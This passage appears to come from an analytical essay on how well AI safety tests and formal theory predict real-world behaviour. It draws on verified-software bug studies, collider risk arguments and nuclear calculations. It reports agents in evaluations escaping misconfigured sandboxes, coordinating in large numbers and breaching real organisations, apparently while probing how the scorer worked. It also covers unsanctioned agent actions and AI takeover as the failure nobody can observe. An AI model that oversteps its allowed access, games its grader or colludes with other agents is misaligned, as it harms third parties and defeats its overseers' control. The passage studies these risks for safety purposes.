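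In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its sandbox would contain the agents and that they were isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

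Kumari notes that OpenAI's disclosure doesn't conclude that the agents recognised a test. OpenAI describes them as highly focused on solving the evaluation, so hiding the signs of a test might not have prevented the attack. The agents were also interacting on a scale that testing one model at a time could not have revealed.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were assumed to be closed off from real targets, but they were misconfigured and were not.

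A model may also mistake the real world for a test and do real damage because it believes nothing is at stake. An agent told to attack practice targets, for example, might treat a company's server as another exercise. In 2025, models tended to guess "test" too often, and in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases they mentioned an evaluation up to 23.5 per cent of the time. Training a model to behave well only when it believes the consequences are real would increase this danger.

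In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. That is about 8 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. If the actions had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. They may have been concentrated because some situations make such actions more likely, or because an agent that has overstepped once is more likely to do so again. A monitor that stops a run after the first unsanctioned action could prevent many of the later ones, provided the first does no serious harm.

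### Measurements in pairs

To learn how well tests predict real-world behaviour, developers need to compare the same model facing the same kind of decision in both settings, judged by the same standard. Test results and real-world records collected separately aren't enough. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is a start, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in the real world. To find out why a gap exists, developers would also have to change one condition at a time.

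| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Real cases and reconstructed copies of them | the size of the overall gap |
| Copies with and without a statement of what the test measures | the effect of the model's beliefs |
| Copies with simulated tools and with real tools in a sealed network | the effect of realism |
| Short copies and copies that run as long as the real task | the effect of duration |
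| One agent alone and many agents together | the effect of interaction |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards and compare how it behaves under each. If its behaviour follows what it believes the grader rewards, good test results are weak evidence of what it will do where it expects no grader.

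Developers need a manageable number of cases to detect a difference between tests and use when failures are common. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a failure rate of 2 per cent in tests from 3 per cent in use, they need about 3,800 cases in each setting. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, they need about 235,000 in each. Developers have that much traffic, but outside evaluators generally can't see it because real conversations are private. Assessors working inside the companies could check the pairs of test and real-world results and publish the totals.

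The case for testing would be strongest if the gap between behaviour in tests and in the open world stayed small, or at least stable, as models gained new tools and became better at recognising tests. Developers could then correct a test score for the gap before release and check afterwards whether the correction held. If the gap changed direction from one model to the next, or grew as models became better at recognising tests, a good score would be weak evidence of how the next release would behave. Hsu and Arnesen's six models all had gaps in the same direction, but the largest was almost four times the smallest.

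Comparing a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use can show how well the tests predict it, but only for failures that people can safely observe in real use. This excludes an attempt to seize control, the failure that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

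## Whether theory can be trusted where nothing has been tested

Developers most need a theory for failures that nobody can safely observe, but that means trusting the theory in conditions where nobody has tested it. Some researchers think the search for such a theory is hopeless because they believe any guarantee about a sufficiently capable AI system is mathematically impossible.

### The argument from the halting problem

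*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. The argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

To see why, suppose somebody has written such a program, H. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's output is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, H has to predict whether D itself will finish, and D does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

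Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that a perfect detector of harm can't exist either:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input, and write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. Running T affects nobody, so the new program does harm only if T finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since nothing can do this for every T, there is no such checker.

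Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can sort all of them correctly. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether letting it act is safe.

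The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion with different arguments. He argues that people can't predict exactly what a system more intelligent than they are will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. He also argues that every verifier needs another to check it, in an endless chain. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he doubts that anyone will ever be able to fully control a superintelligence.

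### A proof about one program

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers can still build one that blocks any program it can't prove harmless, though it will block some harmless programs too. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any attempt to solve the halting problem must fail in infinitely many cases, but can still succeed in others.

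Engineers can also design a program so that the proof is easy. Suppose a controller runs some unknown program T for at most one second. If T returns a number between 0 and 10 in that time, the controller passes the number on. Otherwise it stops T and sends a 5. Even if nobody can work out what T will do, or whether it would ever have finished, it is easy to prove that the controller always sends a number between 0 and 10, provided that T can't interfere with it. The verified gate on the water tank worked the same way.

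This also answers much of Yampolskiy's argument. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's next move, but she can be sure it will be legal if a computer rejects illegal moves. The chain of verifiers can end with a checker short enough for people to read in full. They might still overlook a mistake in it, so a small risk of error remains.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Among programs with five internal states, the record-holder since 1989 had stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. No general method can settle such questions for every program. In 2024, however, an online collaboration completed a computer-checked proof that covered every five-state program and confirmed the record, using arguments that worked for particular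 programs and groups of programs. Settling the behaviour of these programs took 35 years, though they are far simpler than a phone app.

Another reply is that real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. In principle, one could run the machine until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat itself forever. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Language models pose a similar problem. A model always produces its next word in a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise there either, but a vocabulary of 100,000 items allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 items. Nobody could check that many states or prompts one by one.

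Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They say that formal verification works for tasks such as train scheduling, but that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. This is a good objection to proving things about the whole system, but a weaker one to using a gate that restricts only the system's outputs. With a gate, the hard part is defining harm in terms of those outputs, and the halting problem has no bearing on that.

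Part of the claim still holds despite these replies. Regulators can't demand a tool that correctly classifies every AI system as safe or unsafe. Any checker that never passes a dangerous program must also reject infinitely many safe ones, and these may include networks that nobody designed to be provably safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they think it far less obvious that people could be so relaxed about a superintelligence.

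### Where the bugs were in verified software

Even a correct proof about a suitable program can fail to protect anyone if the proof's assumptions don't hold in the real world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them fails. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. A computer had checked the proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs across the three systems.

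| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | One lost message could stop a server from ever showing later updates |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

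Most of the bugs came from assumptions that seem reasonable until somebody writes them down. Chapar's algorithms relied on a network that delivers every message once, but its servers communicated in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi's programmers assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it didn't. In another case, a client could hide a second command inside an ordinary request, which made the server give wrong answers to later requests. Ariane 5 likewise failed because its trajectory broke an assumption that had held on Ariane 4.

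The zero in the last row is the best evidence in this section for the value of proof. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors. They found many such errors among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. The sample is only three research prototypes, but it suggests that the proofs worked as intended.

The proofs also made the remaining bugs easier to find, because all 16 were in the specifications, the tools or the connecting code, which typically amounted to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the bugs. A verified gate around an AI system would depend on assumptions about much more of the world, including sensors, machines and perhaps people, and testers can't check these as thoroughly as a few hundred lines of code.

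### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose that experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

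Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if it were flawed, with a chance of one in a thousand. The formula then gives

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The real risk is about a thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave a risk of one in a trillion, the total risk would barely change.

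One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten biomedical papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

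A long argument has many places for such errors. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In one influential analysis, the estimated risk was below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

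The argument that the collider was safe relied on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument, which was that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

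Ord and colleagues argue that safety claims can still be useful even though any argument, including their own, could be flawed, because a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the problem. If each of the two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. With the other figures from the example unchanged, the total risk falls back to about two in a billion.

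Physicists used this method for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. They argued that it would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if it were stable and neutral, any kind that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought these arguments were much stronger together than any one alone, though they still wanted further analysis. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. By the formula, nobody can justify such a number unless they are almost as sure that the argument is correct.

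### Two calculations from nuclear weapons work

While physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that its heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took this worry to Hans Bethe and others, and they concluded that it would not happen. In 1946, a year after the first test, three Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report on the calculations. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main finding, that energy losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

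For such a fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to produce more energy than it lost. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The physicists had never measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. Even with this assumption, they calculated that the air would lose more energy than it produced at every temperature.

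The margin shrank as the temperature rose, until the losses were less than three times the gains. But a bomb would have had to burn well over a thousand tonnes of fission fuel completely, and put all the energy into the air, to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The three scientists still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory re-examined the problem and concluded that no bomb could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or its oceans.

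The other calculation predicted the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 residents received excessive doses. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

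The bomb used a new kind of fuel containing two forms of lithium. According to the usual explanation, the designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But lithium-7 also reacted under the intense conditions of the explosion and added a great deal of energy. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model. The designers knew the relevant physics but left out a reaction that mattered.

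The earlier physicists and the designers of Castle Bravo worked in the same field with largely the same laws. One important difference is that the earlier physicists only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another. Where they didn't know something, they assumed the worst, so better measurements could only strengthen their conclusion. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a best estimate of the yield, and any reaction they left out would make the real explosion larger than that estimate. The omission would have done far less harm if they had planned the evacuation zone on the assumption that all the lithium would react.

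Castle Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction. An error that large in the ignition calculation could have used up most or all of its safety margin at the highest temperatures. The conclusion was safer than that margin suggests because the bombs were also far too small to heat enough air to ignite it.

The Earth's survival is weak evidence that physicists are good at such calculations, because if the ignition calculation had been wrong, nobody would have been left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom make a similar point about planets. It would therefore be a mistake to count this as one success for theory and one failure. The worst-case assumptions and the independent result from 1979 are much better evidence than the Earth's survival.

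### Why bridges stopped falling down

Bridges don't have this problem, because when one fails, people are still alive to study why. Dalrymple and colleagues credit theory with reducing bridge collapses. About 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate has since fallen to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

These figures are less precise than they look. The first comes from a popular history by David McCullough and covers new bridges in a period of hurried construction. The second comes from a 2014 study and appears to cover bridges of all ages. "Within the decade" is also ambiguous, since a bridge built in 1879 would have had to stand only a year to count as a success. But even if the first figure were five times too high, failures would still have become more than ten times rarer.

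It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from theory. Builders also switched from iron to steel, and governments introduced regular inspections. Practice also helped improve the theory, because engineers could test a beam until it broke, load a finished bridge with heavy vehicles, and examine the wreckage when a bridge collapsed. Bridges therefore support trust in a theory that engineers have corrected many times after failures. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and reply that nobody would be able to study the failure and correct the theory after an AI system had taken control.

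### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The theories that worked relied on known laws, large margins and independent checks of their assumptions. For some uses of AI, such as running the water tank described earlier, engineers can have all three.

No known law connects a trained network's weights to how the network will behave when it gains new abilities and options. Scaling laws predict only average loss, and even a genuine law may fail outside the range where people have tested it, as Newton's laws do.

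No one knows how to build a safety margin into the model itself, either. An engineer can make a beam three times as strong as it needs to be, but there is no agreed unit for how far a model is from deceiving its developers. The debate theorem leaves almost no room for error, since it assumes that the players come within a few millionths of their best possible reward. Developers can confine a system with a margin, for example by giving it much less access than it would need to do serious damage, but they lose that margin whenever they connect the system to more tools.

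Independent checks are the easiest of the three to arrange. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, using different theories to predict the same risk, and having one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses it. OpenAI's requirement for a written dissent partly serves this purpose. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a theory on smaller, more common accidents. For AI, published forecasts of failure rates would expose many bad theories, but a system waiting for a single large opportunity might cause no small accidents to test a theory on.

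An assumption can also be true when someone checks it and become false later. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an accident before other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They say developers of powerful AI should assume such changes will happen, because the systems themselves will help cause them.

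The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows why this matters more for AI than for colliders. In the earlier example, a flawed argument led to disaster only once in a thousand cases, because the laws of physics operate regardless of mistakes in a safety report. But a capable AI system with harmful goals might seek out those mistakes. The table keeps the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

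| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nearly certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Nobody can measure the figure in the first column for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where people often have to rely on rough, disputed expert judgements and can't avoid the choice by waiting for better numbers. In the worst row, the total risk equals the chance that the argument is flawed. To reduce it to one in a million, developers would need an argument with only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, or two independent arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

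No safety argument for a general-purpose AI system comes close to that. If each step of a 30-step argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is about 26 per cent. Proof checkers can make the deductive steps almost free of error, so nearly all of the remaining risk would lie in the steps that connect the proof to the world, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study.
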